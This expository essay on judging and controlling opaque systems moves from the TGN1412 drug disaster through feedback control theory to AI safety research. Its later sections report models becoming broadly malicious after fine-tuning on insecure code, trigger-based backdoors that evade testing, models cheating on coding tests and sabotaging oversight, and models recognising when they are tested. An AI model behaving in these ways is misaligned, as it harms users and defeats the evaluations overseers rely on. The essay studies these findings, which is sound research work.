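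All six survived. The sickest spent 21 days in intensive care and developed patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) mentions amputations. Regulators tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination and no mistakes in its manufacture or use. The drug itself had caused the reaction, called a cytokine storm.

### Why the tests missed it

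One early suggestion was that CD28 has a slightly different shape in macaques, but Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016) note that TGN1412 binds to it equally well in both species. They think the most important difference is which cells carry CD28. Effector memory T cells are left over from earlier infections and can release inflammatory cytokines very quickly. In humans these cells carry CD28, but in macaques they stop making it. The drug therefore had nothing to bind to on these cells in the monkeys, and even a very large dose did no visible harm.

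The rodent tests were misleading for a different reason. *Rapid Regulatory T-Cell Response Prevents Cytokine Storm in CD28 Superagonist Treated Mice* (Gogishvili, Langenhorst et al., 2009) reports that mice given an equivalent antibody had only harmless levels of cytokines. In mice whose regulatory T cells had been removed beforehand, the same treatment released inflammatory cytokines throughout the body. So in normal mice, the drug's intended effect was strong enough to hide the dangerous one.

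Tests on human blood cells in a dish also failed to predict the reaction. According to *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* (2018), T cells respond to the drug only if contact with other cells has primed them. The priming happens in the body's tissues but wears off while the cells circulate in the blood, where laboratories get them. After the trial, researchers produced the reaction in human cells by drying the antibody onto plastic, and another team did so by packing the cells closely together for two days before adding the drug.

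Three kinds of test therefore gave the same falsely reassuring result, each for a different reason. Agreement between tests is usually good evidence, but it is weaker when every test uses a substitute for what is being studied.

The explanation took years to work out and may still be incomplete. In *Were monocytes responsible for initiating the cytokine storm in the TGN1412 clinical trial*, Sandilands, Wilson and colleagues (2010) proposed that monocytes, a different type of white cell, started the reaction. *Living in LALA land*, a 2024 review, accepts that CD28 matters but argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to other immune cells.

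### How knowing the mechanism could have warned

Humans and macaques differ in thousands of ways, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to any given drug. A researcher needs some understanding of how the drug works to know which differences matter. Laboratories in 2006 could easily have checked which of a macaque's T cells carry CD28, but only someone who suspected that effector memory cells were involved would have had a reason to check.

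People already knew of reasons for caution. The drug bypassed one of the body's safeguards, and other antibodies that act on immune cells had caused milder cytokine storms. TeGenero discussed this risk in its briefing document for the trial, but judged it to be fairly low because of the tests in monkeys.

Basic pharmacology also shows that the dose was much less cautious than it looked. The share of CD28 molecules that the drug occupies depends on its concentration:

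share occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + concentration that occupies half)

For TGN1412, the concentration that occupies half of the receptors is about 0.28 micrograms per millilitre. A 70-kilogram man has about 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram gives him 7 milligrams of the drug, or 2.8 micrograms per millilitre of plasma, so the share of receptors occupied is 2.8 ÷ (2.8 + 0.28), or 91%. The table gives the share for other doses, including those in a later trial of the same drug. These figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that all of the drug stays in the plasma.

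| Dose | Milligrams per kilogram | Share of CD28 occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose given to the monkeys | 50 | over 99.9% |
| Dose given to the volunteers in 2006 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Lowest dose expected to have any effect in people | 0.005 | 33% |
| Highest dose in the later trial | 0.007 | 41% |
| Starting dose in the later trial | 0.0001 | 1% |

Dividing the monkeys' dose by 500 reduced the drug's binding to its target by only about a tenth, so the safety margin was smaller than it seemed. *"Cytokine Storm" in the Phase I Trial of Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues, 2007) likewise found from tests on human cells that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulated the cells most.

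### The new rules

The British government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. One of their 22 recommendations concerned the starting dose. Companies had usually found the highest dose that did animals no harm and divided it by a safety factor. For risky new drugs, the group also wanted companies to use tests on human cells as well as animals to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, and to start there. *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines* (Breckenridge, 2006), a presentation from the British drug regulator, puts that dose for TGN1412 at 0.005 milligrams per kilogram, a twentieth of what the men received.

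The group also recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and waiting before treating anyone else. St. Clair thinks a longer gap would have spared the other five men. This seems right, since all six reacted within about 90 minutes. European regulators adopted guidelines on both points in 2007.

Giving a drug to one person at a time works best when harm is common and quick. If a drug harms one person in a hundred, the first volunteer will probably be fine. Harm can also take months to appear. Attarwala describes fialuridine, a hepatitis drug that animals had tolerated at doses a hundred times higher than people received. In a 1993 trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the trial at once, but seven other patients still developed severe liver damage, and five of them died.

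TGN1412 later got a new owner and a new name, TAB08. Tyrsin and colleagues, most of whom worked for that owner or advised it, report a trial that began at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and increased it gradually. The volunteers released no inflammatory cytokines, even at the highest dose, which was slightly above the regulator's figure of 0.005. At that dose they did release a cytokine typical of regulatory T cells, as TeGenero had hoped. St. Clair wrote in 2008 that people would probably never know whether a lower starting dose would have prevented the disaster. The later trial suggests that it would have, or at least that the men would have been much less ill.

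### Releasing the brakes to treat cancer

T cells also carry molecules that act as brakes, including CTLA-4 and PD-1. Many tumours carry a molecule that presses the PD-1 brake, which protects them from attack. Checkpoint inhibitors are antibodies that block these brakes, and doctors now use them against many cancers. The drugs can also free T cells to attack healthy skin, bowels, lungs, liver or, more rarely, the heart.

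CheckMate 067, a trial of 945 people with advanced melanoma, compared two of these drugs and a combination of them. The side effects in the table are those that doctors blamed on treatment and classed as severe or life-threatening in the first results, from 2015:

| Treatment | Severe side effects | Alive after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab (blocks CTLA-4) | 27% | 19% |
| Nivolumab (blocks PD-1) | 16% | 37% |
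| Both | 55% | 43% |

In 112 trials that researchers pooled in 2018, side effects killed about 0.4% of patients on drugs that block PD-1 and 1.2% of those on a combination. Many patients accept these risks because advanced melanoma used to kill most people within about a year.

Doctors had some warning of the side effects. In 1995 researchers bred mice without CTLA-4, and the animals died within about a month as T cells invaded their organs. Doctors therefore knew roughly what kind of harm to look for, and they can often control the inflammation with steroids if they catch it early, but they still can't reliably predict which patients will have it. Panoskaltsis, McCarthy and colleagues (2020) point out that less is known about what happens later.

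The commenter's rule is too simple. Jenner went far beyond what anyone understood and mostly succeeded, while cancer doctors understand the immune system's brakes fairly well and still make many patients seriously ill. The rule best fits the TGN1412 trial, in which researchers overrode one of the body's own controls without knowing which cells would respond.

### What carries over to neural networks

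TeGenero's drug passed its test in monkeys because they lacked something that mattered in people. AI developers can be misled in the same way when they test a small model to learn about a large one, or watch an agent in a simulated office before giving it access to a real one. A good result may depend on a feature of the substitute that nobody has noticed.

Unlike TeGenero, which tested its drug on macaques, AI developers can test an exact copy of the model they plan to release. But the test environment still only approximates the real world, and the two can differ in many ways. Understanding how the model works would help developers identify which differences matter, just as a better understanding of the immune system would have helped TeGenero identify the important differences between macaques and humans.

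People are comfortable with their own immune systems for reasons that apply much less to neural networks. Immune systems with T cells have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and animals whose defences failed badly tended not to leave descendants. Immune systems still malfunction, and about one person in ten in Britain has an autoimmune disease. But each immune system is confined to one body, so a faulty one doesn't attack other people. A language model is a few years old at most, and the same faulty weights can be running in thousands of companies.

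1a3orn's example also fails to distinguish living with an immune system from altering one. People have little choice about living with one and are mostly relaxed about it, but they are much warier of altering one. Regulators require companies that want to try it to test on animals first, start with tiny doses and wait a long time between volunteers. A company that trains and releases a new model is more like TeGenero than like a person with a healthy immune system.

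## Controlling a system without knowing its mechanism

TeGenero expected its drug to calm the immune system, but in people it did the opposite. Controlling a system can require very little knowledge of how it works, but it requires knowing which way the system will respond.

### How little a controller needs to know

Feedback control means measuring a system's output and correcting the error. Suppose that a shower is x degrees too hot and that the person in it turns the temperature dial by u degrees. Afterwards the error is:

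new x = x + b × u

Here b is how far the water temperature really moves for each degree on the dial. The simplest rule is to turn the dial down by however much the water is too hot, so that u = −x. The new error is then (1 − b) times the old one. The table follows a shower that starts 8 degrees too hot, with negative numbers for water that is too cold:

| b | Start | After one correction | After two | After three |
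|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |
| −1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

If b is anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, each correction at least halves the error. If b is 2.5, each correction overshoots by more than the last. If a plumber has connected the dial backwards, so that b is −1, each correction doubles the error. The only things the person needs to know about the plumbing are therefore the sign and rough size of b. Turning the dial slightly and waiting will usually reveal both.

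The rule also needs an accurate measurement. Suppose an automatic shower follows the same rule, but its thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. The water will settle 3 degrees too cold, while the thermometer shows the target temperature.

### Having enough responses

Even a controller with perfect knowledge may have too few ways to respond. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made this precise in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most one disturbance per response, so:

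number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, at least 3 outcomes remain. For example, suppose a child moves the hour hand of a stopped clock forward from 12 by 0 to 11 whole hours, and a parent can only move it back by 0, 3, 6 or 9 hours. The parent can always bring the hand to one of 12, 1 or 2, but not always to 12.

The assumption often fails in practice, because one response can deal with many disturbances. A roof keeps out rain, snow and hail without anyone having to identify which is falling. Developers of language models need responses like this, since they could never write a separate rule for everything users might type. Training is useful partly because correcting a model on some examples also changes what it does on others.

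### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is much narrower than its title suggests, and it does not prove that controlling a system requires understanding it.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as consistent as possible. They measure this by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. Suppose the regulator sometimes chooses one response to a particular state of the system and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. So the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count any such rule from states to responses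 as a model of the system.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that the good regulator theorem is far weaker than its paper's title suggests. The shower rule u = −x qualifies as a model, although it includes nothing about pipes or boilers. A brick that holds a door open also qualifies, since it responds to every wind in the same way. The theorem assumes that the regulator can see the system's whole state, so the regulator never has to infer anything hidden. A good regulator in the theorem's sense may also be useless, since a thermostat that kept a house at exactly 5°C all year would count as perfect.

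Wentworth proved a stronger version for a regulator that observes only part of the system and must store information before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Roughly, if the tasks are varied enough, the regulator must store everything its observations reveal about the system's state. But both versions concern what the regulator must contain, not what its makers must know, so neither shows that developers must understand a network to control it.

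### Training as control

Gradient descent is a form of feedback control. The one-weight network near the beginning learned to multiply by three, so we can measure its error as the distance between its weight and 3. With a step size of 0.1, each step reduced that error to a fifth of its previous size, just like the shower when b is 0.8. A step size of 0.3 would have made b 2.4, and the weight would have swung further from 3 at every step. Developers can find a step size that works by trial and error, without knowing what procedure the network will learn.

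In the thread under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, 1a3orn gave this kind of control as one reason for comfort. 1a3orn wrote that engineers can't predictably alter a rocket's exhaust once it is burning, but can alter the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. Similarly, 1a3orn argued, developers can't predictably edit a finished language model without training it, but can alter a model in training in "pretty predictable ways".

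Engineers also learned to prevent a dangerous instability in rocket engines without fully understanding it. In the 1960s, the burning gases in the F-1, the main engine of the Moon rocket, sometimes began to oscillate violently enough to destroy the engine. Engineers tried different designs and set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the burning settled down again. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests, and the engineers knew throughout exactly which failure they were trying to prevent.

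1a3orn also made four predictions in December 2023:

1. Every language model that is good at chess will have a lot of chess in its training data. This seems to have held up. OpenAI disclosed that month that GPT-4's training data included games by strong players. But most companies keep their data secret, so nobody can check every model.
2. The first language models that are good agents will have learned from a lot of agent-like data, and will be best where they have the most good data. This looks broadly right. Companies now train models on long sequences of actions with software tools, and agents became useful early in programming. Programming also has the advantage that a computer can check much of the work, which may matter as much as the amount of data.
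3. With enough of this data, someone could make a very effective agent that does badly, compared with GPT-4, on MMLU, a widely used test of textbook knowledge. This has not had a clear test. The leading agents also do very well on such tests, and their makers have little reason to build one that doesn't.
4. Even when interpretability is about twenty times better, people will still usually give models new behaviour by training them. Companies still do this, though nobody can say how many times better interpretability has become.

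These predictions are good, but they are mostly about whether training on something produces the behaviour the trainers wanted, and they don't cover what else it produces. 1a3orn thought that understanding how models generalise from their training data was the best way to control them, and complained that about ten times as many safety researchers were studying the models' internals. Another commenter replied that looking inside is one way to study generalisation, just as someone who wants to know how a car performs should drive it and also open the bonnet.

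### Access to every weight

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope took the argument further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* quotes at length. Parents and teachers can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. Belrose and Pope are struck by how well these crude methods work, since most people end up fairly decent. AI developers can do much more, because gradient descent calculates a correction for every weight, and they can run the same experiment thousands of times, resetting the model's memory so that it can't adapt.

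They also argue that training would tend to remove a network's secret plan to kill people, because maintaining the plan would take up circuitry that gradient descent could repurpose to improve performance in training.

Byrnes objected that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, though he suspected that brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent. He also expected future AI to keep learning while in use, as people do. Developers then couldn't simply repeat an experiment, because each one would change the system. Belrose denied that the argument applies only to systems like today's language models, and thought it would hold as long as developers could use their access to a system's insides to train it.

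Being able to adjust every weight is a real advantage, but training corrects only the errors that the loss function measures. In the simplified steering network from earlier, gradient descent could adjust both weights but never changed the difference between them, which determined what would happen at the bridge. Similarly, training may well erode a secret plan if the plan takes up capacity that the network could use to score better. If the plan makes no difference to the score, the loss doesn't penalize it, and if it helps the score, training will strengthen it.

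A correction can also alter things that nobody is measuring. Suppose a shower starts 8 degrees too cold, and each degree of warming cools the water from the kitchen tap by half a degree. By the time the shower is right, the kitchen water is 4 degrees colder. The person in the shower has the temperature they wanted and won't know about the kitchen unless someone tells them. A language model uses many of the same weights for everything it does, so correcting how it writes code can change how it answers questions about philosophy.

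Developers often measure only a sign of what they want. If users press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy, a model that learned to make them happy and one that learned to get the button pressed would get the same score. A score for finished tasks may also fail to penalise bad ways of finishing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

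In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti separates two conditions that people may have in mind when they talk about control. "Tracking" means that a scientific tool responds to the standards scientists care about, and "tracing" means that somebody can follow how it gets its results. Both come in degrees. A network that labels a scan as cancer because of a non-medical mark in the image fails at tracking, but it may still get an excellent score, and scientists who can't trace how it works may not find out. Ratti argues that scientists can keep meaningful control over other parts of the process, and is less pessimistic than Humphreys, who thinks machine learning is pushing scientists out of the centre of science.

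Feedback also requires a chance to try again. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to Belrose and Pope, objects that a person who makes a mistake with a sufficiently dangerous system dies, and so can't press thumbs-down and retrain it. This doesn't apply to most errors of today's chatbots, which people can survive and correct, but it matters when someone infers from such corrections that much more powerful systems will be easy to control.

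### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, accidentally discovered the best-known example of training with an unwanted side effect while studying how much language models can report about themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on a small, specialised set of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for simple code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

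The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when the researchers asked it for ratings out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people want. It refused a request for a napalm recipe, but some of its answers to harmless questions were alarming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested expired medicine as a cure for boredom, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

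The team called this emergent misalignment, announced it in February 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described controls that help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. The effect also almost disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching, even though the replies still contained flaws. So the model's broader behaviour depended on what the flaws implied about the assistant that wrote them. The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions far more often than the jailbroken model did.

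The table combines these results with figures from Quanta Magazine and El País' *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos* (2026):

| Model | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Secure code | None |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code that the user asked for | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
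| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, was affected less than GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini showed no effect unless the researchers asked it for code. Betley told El País that more capable models are better at generalising, and that emergent misalignment is the dark side of the same phenomenon.

Models also became misaligned without being trained on code, after learning to continue lists of numbers that included ones with bad associations, such as 666. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time. In another version of the experiment, Truthful AI trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so somebody testing it without the trigger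 would have found nothing wrong.

When the results came out, some people called them obvious, since the researchers had trained a model to harm its users. As *on emergent misalignment* recounts, Evans replied that before publishing, his team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results and found that they did not expect them. The survey is better evidence of what people would have predicted than claims made once the results were known. The behaviour was unpredictable in kind, in the sense used earlier, at least for the people surveyed.

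### OpenAI's explanation

Evans offered a tentative explanation. A decent assistant would rarely slip a security flaw into someone's code, but a malicious one often would, so each example makes malice slightly more likely. The model could fit the examples by being malicious only when writing code, but training on them doesn't reward it for staying decent elsewhere. This would also explain the teaching control, because a decent assistant might well write insecure code for a class.

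In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to somebody who needed money quickly. Models also became misaligned through reinforcement learning, in which they received only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. The researchers thought the model might already contain some representation of general misbehaviour that training could easily strengthen.

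To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the numbers passing through a network into components that people can sometimes label. Theirs had 2.1 million components. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most, and tested these by turning them up or down. Ten of them strongly affected misalignment.

The strongest feature responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters in the training text, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features were connected with sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens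 the villains, because they would give such advice, so the model also takes on the rest of their behaviour. Some of the models that reason in writing before they answer wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona".

The toxic persona component also worked as an early warning. In experiments that mixed good and bad examples, it was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, but no misalignment showed up in answers to standard questions until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

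This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the outputs, because the researchers changed the component and saw the behaviour change. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was easy to produce, and the fine-tuning had been brief. They also say they only partly understand how the components produce particular behaviours.

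### How easily retraining reversed it

Wang and colleagues then retrained the misaligned model on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misaligned answers. A similar number of examples of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. The fine-tuning that made the model misaligned had used 6,000 examples.

The retraining did not remove all of the misbehaviour. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour decreased but were still above their original levels when the retraining ended. The researchers say their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light retraining can fix every type.

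In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to correct its misalignment, and it stayed well-behaved when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They tested only one model, and not the one OpenAI used, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it shows that an irrelevant feature of the data can make a repair look better than it is.

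### Later studies

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, and larger models were more prone to it. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping more than 90% of the improvement on the intended task. By contrast, El País reports that Betley's team could not separate the intended skill from the wider misbehaviour by interrupting training. The studies used different models, so both findings may be right.

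The persona explanation has gained some support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of directions in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same activity to an untouched model made it misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards, so some of these effects may become predictable.

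Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Rao and colleagues found that some internal signs earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival theories, some emphasising what the training data imply about intent and others the training process itself. It also notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially with the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. Existing remedies reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, and some only hide it, so that a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

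### What each side can claim

People who share 1a3orn's view can point out that the model's behaviour followed from its data. Training on secure code did not cause misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code with an innocent reason. The misalignment appeared after researchers deliberately trained models on large amounts of bad material, so a developer who checks the data carefully might never see it. Further training also reversed much of the misalignment, at least in OpenAI's experiments, before anyone could fully explain it.

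People who share Ruthenis's view can point out that the researchers controlled the code, which they measured, but also got something that almost nobody expected. The model would have passed the obvious safety test, a request for napalm. Retraining helped only after somebody had noticed the problem. Betley told El País that completely general remedies may not be possible with current models, and that reliable prevention requires a better understanding of how they learn.

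The experiments with deliberately bad data give little evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. Preliminary work by Wang and colleagues is closer to ordinary training. Models that learned to cheat on real programming problems did not become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. Models can learn to cheat this way without anyone putting bad examples into the data, because code that passes the tests can get a high score without doing the job.

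## What testing from outside can establish

People who trust a neural network usually do so mainly because it has passed tests. Philosophers disagree about whether passing tests can be enough on its own to justify that trust. Statisticians can say fairly precisely how much a set of tests with no failures rules out.

### Trust by track record

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) defends this kind of trust in computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. If scientists had to check every step, they could never believe a simulation's result. Under Durán and Formanek's alternative, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow it.

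They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how either machine works.

Somebody still has to find out which machine is reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence:

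- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness. Several differently built models give the same result. For example, epidemiologists compared two simulations of flu in Italy, only one of which represented people individually.
- A history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

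This evidence has to be reliable too. A simulation that needs a random starting arrangement can't be trusted if the program supplying the random numbers is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends. Verification is also mostly unavailable for language models, because nobody has equations for good conversation to compare the models with.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts protein shapes, has an unusually good record. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and a high proportion of those that researchers have checked against data were very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing that its next prediction will be at least an excellent approximation.

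People can rely on a network that makes many mistakes if they check what it finds. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. In that search, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network learned from their work and then searched the whole archive. It reported 2,487 new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, so nearly a third failed the check. The network wasn't very reliable by itself, but the scientists' checks made the search reliable without anyone needing to know how the network recognised a trail.

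The philosophers who discuss this case think scientists can trust an opaque method if its training data are varied, someone keeps track of its biases, and it has performed well on questions with known answers. On new questions, they also want independent methods to agree with its results. They would not accept a discovery that rested mainly on machine learning without independent evidence or a separate argument that the method is reliable.

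Duede (2022) argues that scientists can't justify relying on deep learning by past success alone, whether that of the field in general or of a particular model. This seems too strong for AlphaFold's next prediction about a familiar kind of protein, but more plausible for a protein unlike any in its training data. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that reliability may justify believing a result without morally justifying what people do with it. For example, a prisoner refused parole may be owed a reason, even if the system that advised the parole board is usually right.

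### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails in a share p of its uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be only 5% likely, we solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

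p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. They call this the rule of three.

If a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule allows up to 3 failures in 10,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that is up to 30,000 failures every day:

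| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number could be zero. How much the failures matter depends on their kind, since people could put up with 30,000 clumsy translations a day but not 30,000 deleted company databases.

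### Cars and aircraft

American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

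Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. The same fleet could cover that in about two months. Testing from outside is therefore a good way to learn about common harms but very slow for rare ones.

Regulators hold aircraft control software to a stricter standard, under which a catastrophic failure should happen only about once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone could never certify such low failure rates before the software went into use.

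They also worked out what a clean record predicts for someone who starts with no other information about the system:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = (clean hours so far) ÷ (clean hours so far + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000, but only about a 1% chance of getting through the next 100,000. Engineers who already had good reasons to expect a reliable program could claim better odds, but most of their confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar programs, helped but still fell far short of establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

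Airliners that depend on such software have since built up an excellent safety record. The engineers seem to have been right to trust it, but they could not have shown this in advance by testing alone.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and it doesn't act differently when tested. Neural networks can break all four assumptions.

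Testing a network on data too similar to its training data can be misleading, as a cosmology experiment shows. Researchers trained networks on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes to estimate, from a single galaxy, how much matter its universe contains. The estimates were accurate to within about 10%. But according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, networks trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, which no amount of testing on the first family would have revealed.

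Much smaller differences can matter for language models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. An attacker also won't choose the wording at random, as the Go programs' defeats showed.

Tests are often less independent than they look. If a developer makes 10,000 questions by putting different names into 100 templates, the result may be closer to 100 trials than to 10,000. In that case, by the rule of three, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 3 in 100, rather than 3 in 10,000. Failures in use can also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same faults.

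The system also changes, and strictly speaking, each new version starts its count of clean trials from zero. OpenAI has acknowledged that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for a more capable one, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*. Even a network retrained in the same way, with the same test score, can have different hidden faults because of underspecification. A popular model with 100 million uses a day reaches three billion in a month, but its users are then the ones who run into the failures, and somebody still has to notice them.

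### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software reduced emissions during the test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed this, because the cars would have kept passing.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which researchers showed nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall. On records of AI agents at work, it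 scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also labelled too many records as tests.

Those models were answering a direct question, so the study doesn't show how often models think about tests unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed that it suspected a test in about 13% of cases during one set of safety checks, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Earlier models did so much less often.

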